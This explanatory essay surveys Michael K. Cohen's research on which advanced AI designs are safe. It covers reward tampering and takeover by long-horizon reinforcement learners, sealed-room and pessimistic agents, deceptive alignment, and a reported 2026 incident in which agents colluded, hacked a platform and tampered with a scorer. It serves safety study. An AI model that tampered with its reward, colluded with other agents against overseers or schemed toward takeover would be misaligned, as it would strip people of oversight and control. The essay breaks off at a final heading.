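# Michael K. Cohen on which kinds of advanced AI are safe to build

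## Why does Cohen think long-horizon reward maximizers are dangerous?

Michael K. Cohen is a computer scientist who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. He earned his doctorate at Oxford under Michael Osborne and has written several of his main papers with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists him as a research fellow at UC Berkeley, where he is a postdoc under Stuart Russell. LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, also has a profile of him, *Michael Cohen*, in its team section.

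Cohen thinks one class of algorithms is dangerous, not advanced AI as such. He described the danger in *Michael Cohen*, a profile at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Unless designers take special care, he wrote, advanced agents that plan over the long term in an unfamiliar environment will probably tamper with whatever physical system informs them about their goal, and the likely result is the extinction of biological life.

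### Reward, horizon and an ideal agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of getting a program to do something without telling it how. The program, called an agent, takes actions and receives observations and a numerical reward. It learns which courses of action bring more reward and picks those. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares the agent to a dog working out which actions lead to a treat. An agent's world-model is its learned account of how its actions lead to later observations and rewards.

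The horizon is how far into the future the agent counts reward when it chooses an action. A common way to set it is a discount factor, γ, somewhere between 0 and 1. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have their agent maximize the expected value of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Everything after the first n steps carries a share γⁿ of the total weight. With γ at 0.5, all that happens after the tenth step counts for about a thousandth of the total. With γ at 0.999 it counts for 99 percent, and the agent has every reason to give up a little now for a lot later.

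A Bayesian agent keeps many candidate models of the world and gives each a weight, which rises when the model predicts events correctly and falls when it doesn't. The agent ranks its options by expected reward, averaged across the models according to their weights. Hutter's AIXI is the limiting case. Its candidates are all the environments that a computer program could describe, and those with shorter programs start with more weight. No computer can run AIXI, but Ebtekar and Cohen think it is a suitable mathematical model of advanced agents, partly because large neural networks show a similar bias towards simple explanations.

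Such a model is useful because it allows some reasoning about systems nobody has built. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024 that the way to reason about such a system is to consider its incentives and the beliefs we can expect it to have. A very capable agent should have correct beliefs wherever it sees the evidence, whatever code it runs.

### The box and the camera

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, AI Magazine, 2022) begins by assuming away most of what people usually worry about. Suppose a magic box accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera records the display, a character-recognition program turns the image into a digit string, and an agent receives that string as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number. Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions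 in order in a long interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Cohen argued that replacing the camera with a verbal instruction to make the world better would require a way to turn a string of text into a program that acts on its meaning. He had seen no convincing proposal for doing this. Chatbots do follow written instructions, but partly because developers trained them on ratings, and a rating is also a number that a machine records and passes on.

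Cohen first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would. He gives the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to guess what earns points and test those guesses, then exploit what it learned in the remaining rounds. He thinks much economically valuable work works the same way.

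The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when it is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it. Cohen added that this assumption need not hold, since he had designed an agent for which it fails, but he expects it to hold for agents produced by ordinary progress in RL.

The agent could explain its past rewards with either of two world-models. Reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera sees in the proximal model. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models predicted every past reward equally well, so only the weight the agent gave each model at the start can separate them. The third assumption is that the agent did not start out heavily biased toward the distal model. Cohen argues that for an agent that already has to understand cameras,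 computers and much else about the world, the proximal model is hardly more complicated to represent than the distal one, so it should get a comparable weight.

The fourth assumption is that the agent would lose little reward by testing which model is right. It could do this by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Whether the test is worth running depends on the agent's horizon. Suppose the box reads 0.6 and the agent would lose at most one full reward by running the test. If the camera model is right, the agent can then gain an extra 0.4 at every step. With N steps left and a weight p on the camera model, the test is worth running when 0.4pN is greater than 1. If p is one in ten and N is a million, 0.4pN is 40,000. If p is one in a billion and N is five, which is roughly Cohen's own example of an agent that should not bother, 0.4pN is two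 billionths.

When the agent runs the test, it receives the number on the paper, which contradicts the box model's prediction but not the camera model's. From then on, the agent chooses actions to maximize the number the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only so far as it affects the camera.

This problem can arise even when the reward is well chosen, because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel. In this example, the designer made no mistake and the box is always accurate. Cohen therefore dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) had already asked, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, whether capable RL agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. Cohen thinks earlier arguments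 about AI risk missed that the two models fit the evidence equally well.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested using training to break the tie, by holding up the paper a few times and pressing a button that marks those rewards as invalid. Cohen replied that the camera model would still fit if amended to say that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. But the amendment makes the model a bit more complicated, and he allowed that enough interventions like this might lower the model's weight until the agent ignores it. He wanted people to look into this.

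### From the camera to the food supply

The danger comes from the agent's long horizon. An agent that counts reward over a very long future gains little from a trick, such as holding up a piece of paper, that works only until somebody notices and switches the agent off. It does best by making sure that nobody can ever switch it off. The fifth assumption is that, given a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would achieve this, which in Cohen's view means taking over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a game if winning is possible.

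The agent and humans compete for energy. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera. More energy can always reduce those risks a little further. If an action raises the agent's chance of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, an algorithm that ranks actions by expected reward ranks that action higher, however tiny the gain, because it counts nothing against using the energy. People feel that using up energy is bad in itself, but Cohen thinks it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent. Humans need some of the same energy to grow food. On this account, they die because they lose a competition for resources, even if the agent bears them no malice.

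The hosts pressed Cohen on whether the agent could simply overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward instead of taking over. He answered that the hack alone is a poor plan, because the operators would see a useless machine and shut it down. The agent would still have to guard the computer, which leads back to a takeover. He added that once reward is almost certain, untried actions such as taking apart its own hardware start to look unattractive, because something might go wrong. The same reasoning applies to some extent to the fortress, since at some point building it further may add more risk than it removes. But that is little comfort, because the agent would have dealt with anyone able to switch it off long before then.

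Cohen gave a much shorter version of the argument on the Center for AI Policy podcast. He said that advanced reinforcement learners are likely to be extremely competent at maximizing reward, and that truly maximizing expected reward requires eliminating potential threats. An advanced enough RL agent would therefore probably seek to eliminate threats to its reward. He called this version "not quite careful enough" but basically correct, and said the paper supports it.

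The paper's longer argument fills a gap in the short version, which doesn't specify what the agent takes reward to be. An agent certain that reward comes only from a satisfied human would also maximize reward, but it would have good reason to leave that human in charge, since losing control would probably leave the human dissatisfied. The example of the box and the camera explains how maximizing reward could lead an agent to seek control over its delivery. The six assumptions also give a designer much more to work on than the two premises do.

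### Is reward what a trained system pursues?

The best-known objection comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* on the site TurnTrout. In the training methods Turner has in mind, reward is a factor in the formula that adjusts a neural network's weights, and behavior that came before high reward becomes more likely. The network need not receive the reward number or pursue it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He strongly disagrees with people who expect very capable trained systems to be reward optimizers. One of Cohen's interviewers compared the process to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which makes the dogs better at a trick without any of them learning that someone is selecting.

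In reply, Cohen first suggested dropping the word "reward". An agent that moves from one new video game to the next needs some observation, such as the score, that it treats as evidence about what it should be doing. That observation has a physical source, which the agent can interfere with. The same is true of a chatbot that treats user messages like "perfect, that's great" as its evidence. Cohen also replied that a system that maximizes reward far better than any person could is unlikely to do so without trying. He regards the claim that a chess program just wants to win at chess as his own view in different words, since it means the program is certain that reward comes from winning. Such certainty requires an enormous built-in bias, which designers should either create deliberately or not rely on.

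Cohen and Turner are partly talking about different machines. An agent like AIXI is built to rank actions by predicted reward, so Turner's point doesn't apply to it. In a follow-up on TurnTrout, Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient RL, the family of methods that adjusts a network directly towards rewarded behavior. LawZero's summary of Cohen's result is about algorithms that explicitly plan with a learned world-model. The remaining disagreement is over networks that are trained with policy-gradient methods and are capable enough to plan.

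For those networks, the experiment with the paper looks less decisive. A person who holds a match to a thermometer and sees the reading jump concludes that the thermometer is easy to fool, not that the room is warmer. An agent that treats its feedback as fallible evidence about the world would draw the same lesson from the piece of paper. It would conclude that the camera's reading is the goal only if its algorithm treats the number it receives as correct by definition, which is how RL theory defines reward. Whether training makes a network treat feedback this way is an empirical question. Cohen's replies make it plausible for systems that keep learning from feedback as they work, but don't establish it. He concedes that some agents will settle on the wrong goal and stick to it, for instance always running to the right because the prize in training was always on the right. He expects such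 closed-mindedness to limit an agent's abilities.

Humans don't fit Cohen's argument well. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people aim at that. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can only test a trait on real organisms, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. An RL algorithm with a world-model can train a policy on imagined situations and discard policies that fail. This reasonably explains why artificial training should push harder towards reward, but it doesn't show that training will produce a reward maximizer before the system is powerful. In the 2024 interview, Cohen also granted that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. So humans, the only general intelligence available for study, often don't satisfy his third assumption.

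### Can the agent afford the test, and can it win?

Cohen assumes that the agent loses little by experimenting, which is easy to doubt when humans are watching. If someone catches the agent holding paper in front of its camera, it may not get to try again. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually think of an experiment with little downside. He could have gone further, because the agent may not need to run one. A smudge on the lens or a misread digit distinguishes the two models just as well, without the agent having to risk anything.

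Takeover is harder to believe in. One of the hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and an advanced agent might also have to contend with other advanced agents. Cohen agrees that takeover is hard, but he does not accept that other agents would help prevent it if they too are long-horizon reward maximizers. Suppose humans assign somewhat superhuman agents to watch a much stronger one. The stronger agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever if they raise no alarm. By assumption, their algorithms rank that outcome highest, and humans cannot match the offer. Two equally strong agents could share a comet-defense system and leave people out. If designers set one agent to thwart the other, Cohen expects the standoff to be unstable, because the first to lose the trust of the humans listening to it has more or less lost. The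 possibility of bribery is a good argument against using overseers of the same type, but not against using overseers that do not maximize long-run reward, which Cohen does not object to.

When asked, Cohen doubted that somewhat less advanced agents would do somewhat less terrible things for the same reasons. An agent that cannot take over gets switched off if it does anything that looks bad, so behaving well is its best plan. The theory therefore predicts that weaker agents will behave well rather than misbehave in small, conspicuous ways. This is a problem for testing, because a weaker agent's good conduct doesn't show that a more advanced one would be safe.

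### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how that scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. Cotra adds in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. The investigators caution that their data was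 missing some of the activity and that they had to rely on unreliable AI tools for much of the reading.

Some of this closely resembles the example of the box and the camera. The agents formed hypotheses about what determined their score, tested them with experiments, and targeted the scoring mechanism. But the agents that set out to cheat usually had no other way to get a passing score, because the test's developers had mistakenly given them an impossible task. Cohen's agent turns to the camera even when it could still earn reward by improving the world. Still, the first two assumptions now seem less far-fetched. Agents that were supposed to be separate also cooperated readily, which gives some support to Cohen's pessimism about having them police one another.

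The incident is weak evidence that the agents sought reward for its own sake over a long future, and parts of it point the other way. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something, which would be odd if they cared only about their own scores. A long-horizon maximizer of the kind Cohen describes would have seen that hacking another company invites a shutdown, and would have waited. Turner's follow-up essay offers a more modest interpretation of such episodes. What people call reward hacking is nearly always a system finding an unintended way to pass, such as writing the expected answers to a software test into the code, rather than seeking the reward signal itself. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test. Nothing that Wijk and colleagues report shows what the agents would have done with secure control of the scorer and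 no test left to pass.

### Agents outside the argument

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that his conclusion does not apply to every possible design and does not predict which designs people will build. It does not apply to a chess program, for example. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than a world-model containing a planet, a computer and a scorekeeper, so the program has no reason to test anything, and it would struggle to run a test by moving pawns. He said the chatbots of 2024 were technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. His conclusion does mostly apply to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches people and infers their goals. Such an agent might conclude that the purpose of all the behavior it observed was to have human-like actions recorded on its own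 machine, and then seize the machine to keep the recordings coming. Cohen thinks this kind of agent is somewhat more likely to rule out the strange hypothesis from the start.

Cohen thinks the most promising way to find new safety ideas is to take one of the six assumptions and design an agent that violates it, as his own proposals do. A pessimistic agent, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes it cannot rule out, avoids experiments that a rational planner would run. Boxed Myopic AI counts reward only within a short episode, so experiments would use up too much of the episode, and it sits in a sealed room from which it cannot take over before the episode ends. An imitation learner acts as a human demonstrator would, without planning for reward.

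## Can a short horizon or pessimism make a reward maximizer safe?

Several of Cohen's designs still maximize reward. Boxed Myopic AI would gain nothing from a takeover, and his pessimistic agents would not risk one.

### A session in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed locking a human operator in a room with the computer that runs the agent. The agent can only print short texts on a screen. The operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and in each episode it maximizes only that episode's reward. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

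Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent earns about 0.6 a step by answering questions well. It also sees a way to talk the operator into starting a program outside that would eventually seize a data center. The program can't start until the operator has left, and by then all 100 rewards are final, so the plan adds nothing to the agent's total of about 60. If the plan makes the operator leave after step 70, the agent loses the last 30 rewards and ends up with about 42. The plan doesn't increase the agent's reward however well the agent understands the outside world.

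A short horizon would be less reassuring without the room. Cohen pointed out on Hear This Idea that an agent with a one-hour horizon might profit from breaking the clock that ends the hour. Designers would have to consider how long it takes to break a clock, which is probably much less time than it takes to conquer the world. An agent with a short horizon can still learn, because it can use everything it saw in earlier episodes.

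Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extended this work and included a sketch of the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, and enters replies by blocking laser beams. If a sensor detects a leak, the system erases the computer's memory and blows everything up, including the operator. Cohen and his coauthors thought a nation or a large company could afford the room, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

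The agent learns with help from a mentor, a trusted human, other than the operator, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. The more the agent expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to ask for one. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of asking falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the limit the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof requires the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses. That takes an enormous set of hypotheses, which makes the algorithm extremely impractical to run.

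### What the agent has to believe

The data center argument concerns what would really happen, but the agent acts on its world-model. Its rewards end up in a computer's memory, which somebody could change later. One world-model could treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as whatever number a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has tampered with the cell, both models fit the past equally well, just as with the box and the camera. An agent that acted on the second model might try to trick the operator into starting some outside process that changes the cell.

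Cohen and his coauthors try to break this tie through the starting weight the agent gives each world-model. A world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only a limited number of memory cells during one. If outside events can't affect the current episode's reward, the model can treat the outside world as frozen and compute those events after the episode ends. A model in which outside tampering changes the reward has to compute them during the episode, which should take more memory cells. Each extra cell multiplies a model's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β at 0.01, three extra cells cut the weight by a factor of a million.

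The safety result depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. A world-model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on what that episode's actions cause outside. The assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during the episode than the true model does. If this holds, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

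This is plausible but far from obvious. To predict the operator accurately, a model already has to represent much of what the operator knows about the outside world, so the extra memory might be small. A harsh enough β would still penalize a small difference, but it would also penalize the true model relative to cruder ones that need less memory, so the agent may take much longer to find the true model.

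Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for RL agents. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured the network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer, and the task's size by how many numbers describe its state. Larger tasks generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with three state variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But an easier version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400 units, so difficulty matters as well as size. Several of the networks also came from methods that learn to choose actions without modeling the environment. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and offer it mainly to show that the assumption is testable. A better test would compare an environment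 with a larger one that contains it.

### What the sealed room costs

The guarantee is about the long run, and the authors have only informal arguments about what happens before then. They expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is reasonable, but the memory-cell model fits the same early observations, because the cell also held zeros whenever the door opened, so only the memory penalty separates the two models.

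Within an episode, the agent has an incentive to manipulate the operator. It earns reward for a convincing answer, and a correct answer is more convincing only if the operator can tell that it is correct. On Hear This Idea, Cohen called this bad but not a disaster, because the agent has no use for anything the operator does after leaving. He thinks developers could safely tinker with such an agent until its answers were useful, for example by asking it in the next episode for the best case against its own proposal. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and his coauthors reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing.

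These replies address deliberate schemes better than mistakes. An agent that is indifferent to the outside world has no reason to avoid harming it by accident. If the operator leaves the room with a persuasive but flawed design for a drug or a power plant, and other people build it, it can cause harm that nobody planned. Anything that leaves the room would still need independent checks.

The room also makes the agent much less useful. Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that people could build such a system, but conceded that it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. It can contribute only what the operator comes to understand. A company that wants an agent to trade or run a factory would have to give up most of that, so Cohen's other designs let the agent act in the world.

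### Why an agent shouldn't try everything

An agent in the open has to explore, which can be fatal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents whose expected reward is guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually approach the best they can still get. They proved that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

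Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 100 times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 101st try and then gives full reward forever. The agent can't yet tell the two apart, so if it stopped at 100 tries, it would miss that reward in the second environment and break the guarantee. It therefore has to try again. The same reasoning applies after 101 tries, and after every later try. If every try carries at least a 1 percent risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 of them. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly full reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop looking.

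One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. Much RL theory avoids this dilemma by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

The theorem is an argument against demanding this guarantee, but it doesn't show that every reward maximizer is reckless. AIXI lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring once the risk seems too high, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. Their agent, Mentee, aims only to do at least as well as a mentor in the long run, and it leaves exploration to the mentor. When the mentor isn't exploring, however, Mentee maximizes expected reward, so nothing in its design would stop it from attempting a takeover if it became confident that one would work.

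### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) changed how the agent plans. The agent adds its world-models to a set, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. (This β is unrelated to the memory penalty.) It then judges each plan by the worst result any model in the set predicts.

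Suppose three models have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.08. They predict rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 for a familiar plan, and 0.95, 0.9 and 0 for a new one. An ordinary Bayesian agent prefers the new plan because its expected reward is about 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for the familiar one. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps all three models. The worst case is then 0.55 for the familiar plan and 0 for the new one, so the agent picks the familiar plan. With β at 0.85, it keeps only the first two models and picks the new plan.

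The safety proof relies on the fact that, for any event that has never happened, some world-model matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can count against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent plans with, so any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then either finds an action with a better worst case or hands over to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes the event unless it has happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, as long as a program with limited time and memory could recognize it.

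Being "sufficiently pessimistic" can require a β very close to 1. The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the starting weight of the true world-model and c is the disaster model's weight as a fraction of w. If w is a tenth and c is a millionth, keeping this bound below 1 percent requires a β above 0.999999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of training under the mentor can raise w, which helps.

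The agent also asks the mentor to act when it guesses that the mentor could do much better than its own cautious plan. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would and almost never asks. Like the boxed agent, it is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run in a complex world.

Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes built a pessimistic agent called RAMBO, which learns from a fixed set of past data. One neural network is trained to find a policy with high reward, while another is trained to find a model of the world that fits the data but makes that policy do badly. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that a scaled-up version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman. RAMBO's test results suggest that pessimism is a promising way to learn from limited data, but they give little evidence about whether it would restrain an agent that could take over.

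### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar kind of caution with a simpler agent, which maximizes ordinary expected reward instead of searching for a worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that a reward could be −L, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it sees little to gain from a change and could lose far more.

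At every step the agent calculates V, the expected discounted reward of its best plan, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 gives a V of 1. If V is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Let p be the probability that things have gone permanently wrong, so that every reward from now on is −L. In that case the agent gets −L, and otherwise it gets at most 1, so

V ≤ (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

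With L = 999 and p = 0.002, V is at most −1, so the mentor takes over. With p = 0.0001, V is at most 0.9, so the agent might carry on.

The probability p rises in novel situations because the agent has the same prior as AIXI, one that favors worlds with short programs. For a simple event E, such as the agent's first connection to an outside computer, a fairly short program describes a world that runs normally until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent can't rule that world out beforehand, so an action that triggers E has a low expected reward.

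K(E) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognize E from the record of everything the agent has done and seen. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the optimizer (the part of the agent that maximizes reward) never triggers E before a mentor does. Every additional bit in the description of E doubles the L required. A larger L also means that a single precedent isn't enough. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, their formula implies that mentors have to cause at least the first 37 occurrences.

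This would help with the box and the camera even if the agent had already learned, perhaps from a smudge on the lens, that its reward came from the camera. To exploit this, the agent would still have to do something new, such as locking the operators out. If that event has a short enough description and no mentor has ever caused it, the agent won't cause it either.

To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen one with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that regret over T steps is of order T^(2/3+ε), where ε can be any positive number. Ignoring ε and constant factors, this amounts to about 10,000 bad steps in the first million, or 1 percent, and a million in the first billion, or 0.1 percent. The expected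 number of times the agent defers for safety stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The 2020 agent had only one mentor and no guaranteed rate of learning, and its safety bound got worse in more complex environments.

However, the constant factors are a serious problem. One term in the regret bound is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 999, it alone exceeds T until T passes about 2 × 10²⁰, so the bound is uninformative before then. Guarding against a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of at least 10³⁰ (assuming C isn't negative), which makes the wait vastly longer. The agent may do much better than the bound, but the theory doesn't show that one setting of L can make it both safe and competent within a useful time. Ebtekar and Cohen think experiments are needed to tell whether the trade-off is acceptable in practice.

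They also list several limits of the design. No computer can run the agent exactly, though they hope that neural networks can approximate it. The guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. If building a successor is a simple event that no mentor has caused, the theorem should cover it. But mentors who write and run software every day will create many precedents for launching programs, and a description that picks out only the dangerous programs could be long.

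### How far can the agent surpass its mentor?

The pessimistic agents can't tell good novelty from bad, so they avoid both. Curing a disease that no mentor could cure, for example, would be unprecedented, just as a catastrophe would be. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent may be unable to achieve things that none of its mentors can.

A pessimistic agent can still improve somewhat on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The mentor averages 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it averages more than the mentor. Eventually an observer who started out unsure would be 99 percent certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would itself be an unprecedented event. Their safety theorem implies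 that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably let the mentor make the choice that brings the observer to 99 percent, and the mentor will sooner or later flip heads at the right moment.

So the agent can improve on its mentor by choosing more consistently among things the mentor already does, and perhaps by combining them in better ways. Cohen argued on Hear This Idea that an agent can generalize enough from watching the results of human actions to outperform people. The coin example is the only proof of this, and for complex environments he and Hutter offer informal arguments. More adventurous mentors would allow the agent to do more, but someone would first have to show that those mentors are safe.

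If the agent barely surpasses its mentor, there is little reason to prefer it to a system that only imitates the mentor. Cohen said in the same interview that ideally nobody would go near his own suggestions and everyone would stick with imitation learning. He offers his designs in case people won't settle for that.

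## Are systems that imitate people safe, and do they stay safe after reinforcement learning?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitation learner is very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took over and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. An imitator should behave more like a person as it improves, whereas a reward maximizer may behave less like one.

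Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever makes them might seize the world's resources to predict better.
- Paul Christiano (2016) argued that a predictor may give weight to hypotheses in which intelligent beings manipulate its predictions.
- David Krueger (2019) argued that "do X optimally" is often simpler than "do X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version, takeover included.
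- Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued that training might produce an agent inside the network that behaves well only until deployment.
- Gwern Branwen (2022) imagined a text imitator that treats its own output as a story about an AI takeover and continues the story.
- Yudkowsky (2023) argued that anything able to simulate human planning can plan, and so might plan a takeover.

Krueger's argument works only if an imitator is clever enough to take over the world but can't tell a person's plan from an optimal one. Branwen's works only if a human author's story contains a plan that would succeed. Cohen and Hutter answer Yudkowsky's later argument by saying that a planning routine only outputs a plan, which something else would have to carry out. They answer his earlier argument by saying that a process that directs attention has only ever affected the computation around it, so the simplest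 model of its actions leaves out the outside world.

### Manipulators in another universe

Christiano's argument concerns an ideal predictor with AIXI's bias towards short programs. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws, where intelligent life may evolve. Inhabitants of such a universe might realize that predictors elsewhere give weight to universes like theirs. They could then make their universe produce the same data that some important predictor has seen. At a decisive moment they would switch to a false prediction, perhaps one that leads people to build an AI that serves the inhabitants of the simulated universe.

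The honest explanation is complicated too, which makes this less far-fetched than it sounds. It has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out, from everything in the universe, the particular people whose behavior the predictor has seen. Cohen and Hutter reply that the manipulators have to pick out the same people. If the manipulators choose at random among important worlds they could exploit, a program can make that random choice directly, without simulating anyone. If including the manipulators adds 20 bits to the description, the direct hypothesis starts with about a million times as much weight.

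Cohen and Christiano had debated this in 2021, in the comments on Cohen's post *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't observe which parts of their universe the program outputs. In his example, the output depends on 80 instructions with three equally likely settings each. The inhabitants would have to guess among 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and intelligence wouldn't help them because they would have no evidence. Christiano replied that the inhabitants could write their message in many places at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter. He thought a simple program was more likely to read one of those than a particular camera on Earth. Even a 1 percent chance that such a civilization would try this would add only about 7 bits.

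Late in the debate, which appears in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*, Cohen and Christiano had narrowed their disagreement to the relative length of two descriptions. The first picks out a data stream that somebody uses for important predictions, and the second picks out a place where manipulators could write. Cohen thought the first might well be as short as the second and Christiano found that implausible, but nobody knows how to calculate either length.

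In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic found no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guessed that the manipulators probably don't matter in practice. They would need a simple universe, a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. The argument seems weakest for real neural networks, which can't simulate a universe for long enough to produce a civilization every time they make a prediction. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument possibly, but not probably, correct about the AI that people will build.

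### A deceptive agent inside the network

Deceptive alignment is a concern with ordinary neural networks. Training adjusts an imitator's parameters to make the action the person actually took in a given situation more probable. If this produced an agent inside the network that had its own goal and knew it was in training, the agent would imitate well so that training didn't change its goal, then pursue that goal after deployment.

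Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples all involve RL. They have two objections to applying the argument to imitators. The first is that an agent inside an imitator has no reason to plan for a future. It exists only because it helped with one prediction at a time, so it needs only a simpler world-model that ends when the network gives its output.

The second is that the network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the deceptive agent only approves that part's answer, and "a rock could do that". Further training should therefore put the agent's parameters to better use. The agent can't prevent this, because approving the answer is its only safe choice.

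Cohen and Hutter concede that the second objection is not conclusive and depends on the network's design. The first objection seems weaker for language models, because predicting text about how developers train and deploy AI requires learning a lot about the subject. But an agent inside a language model would still have to apply those facts to itself, and Cohen and Hutter see little in a prediction task that would make it do so.

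### Human motives or human limits?

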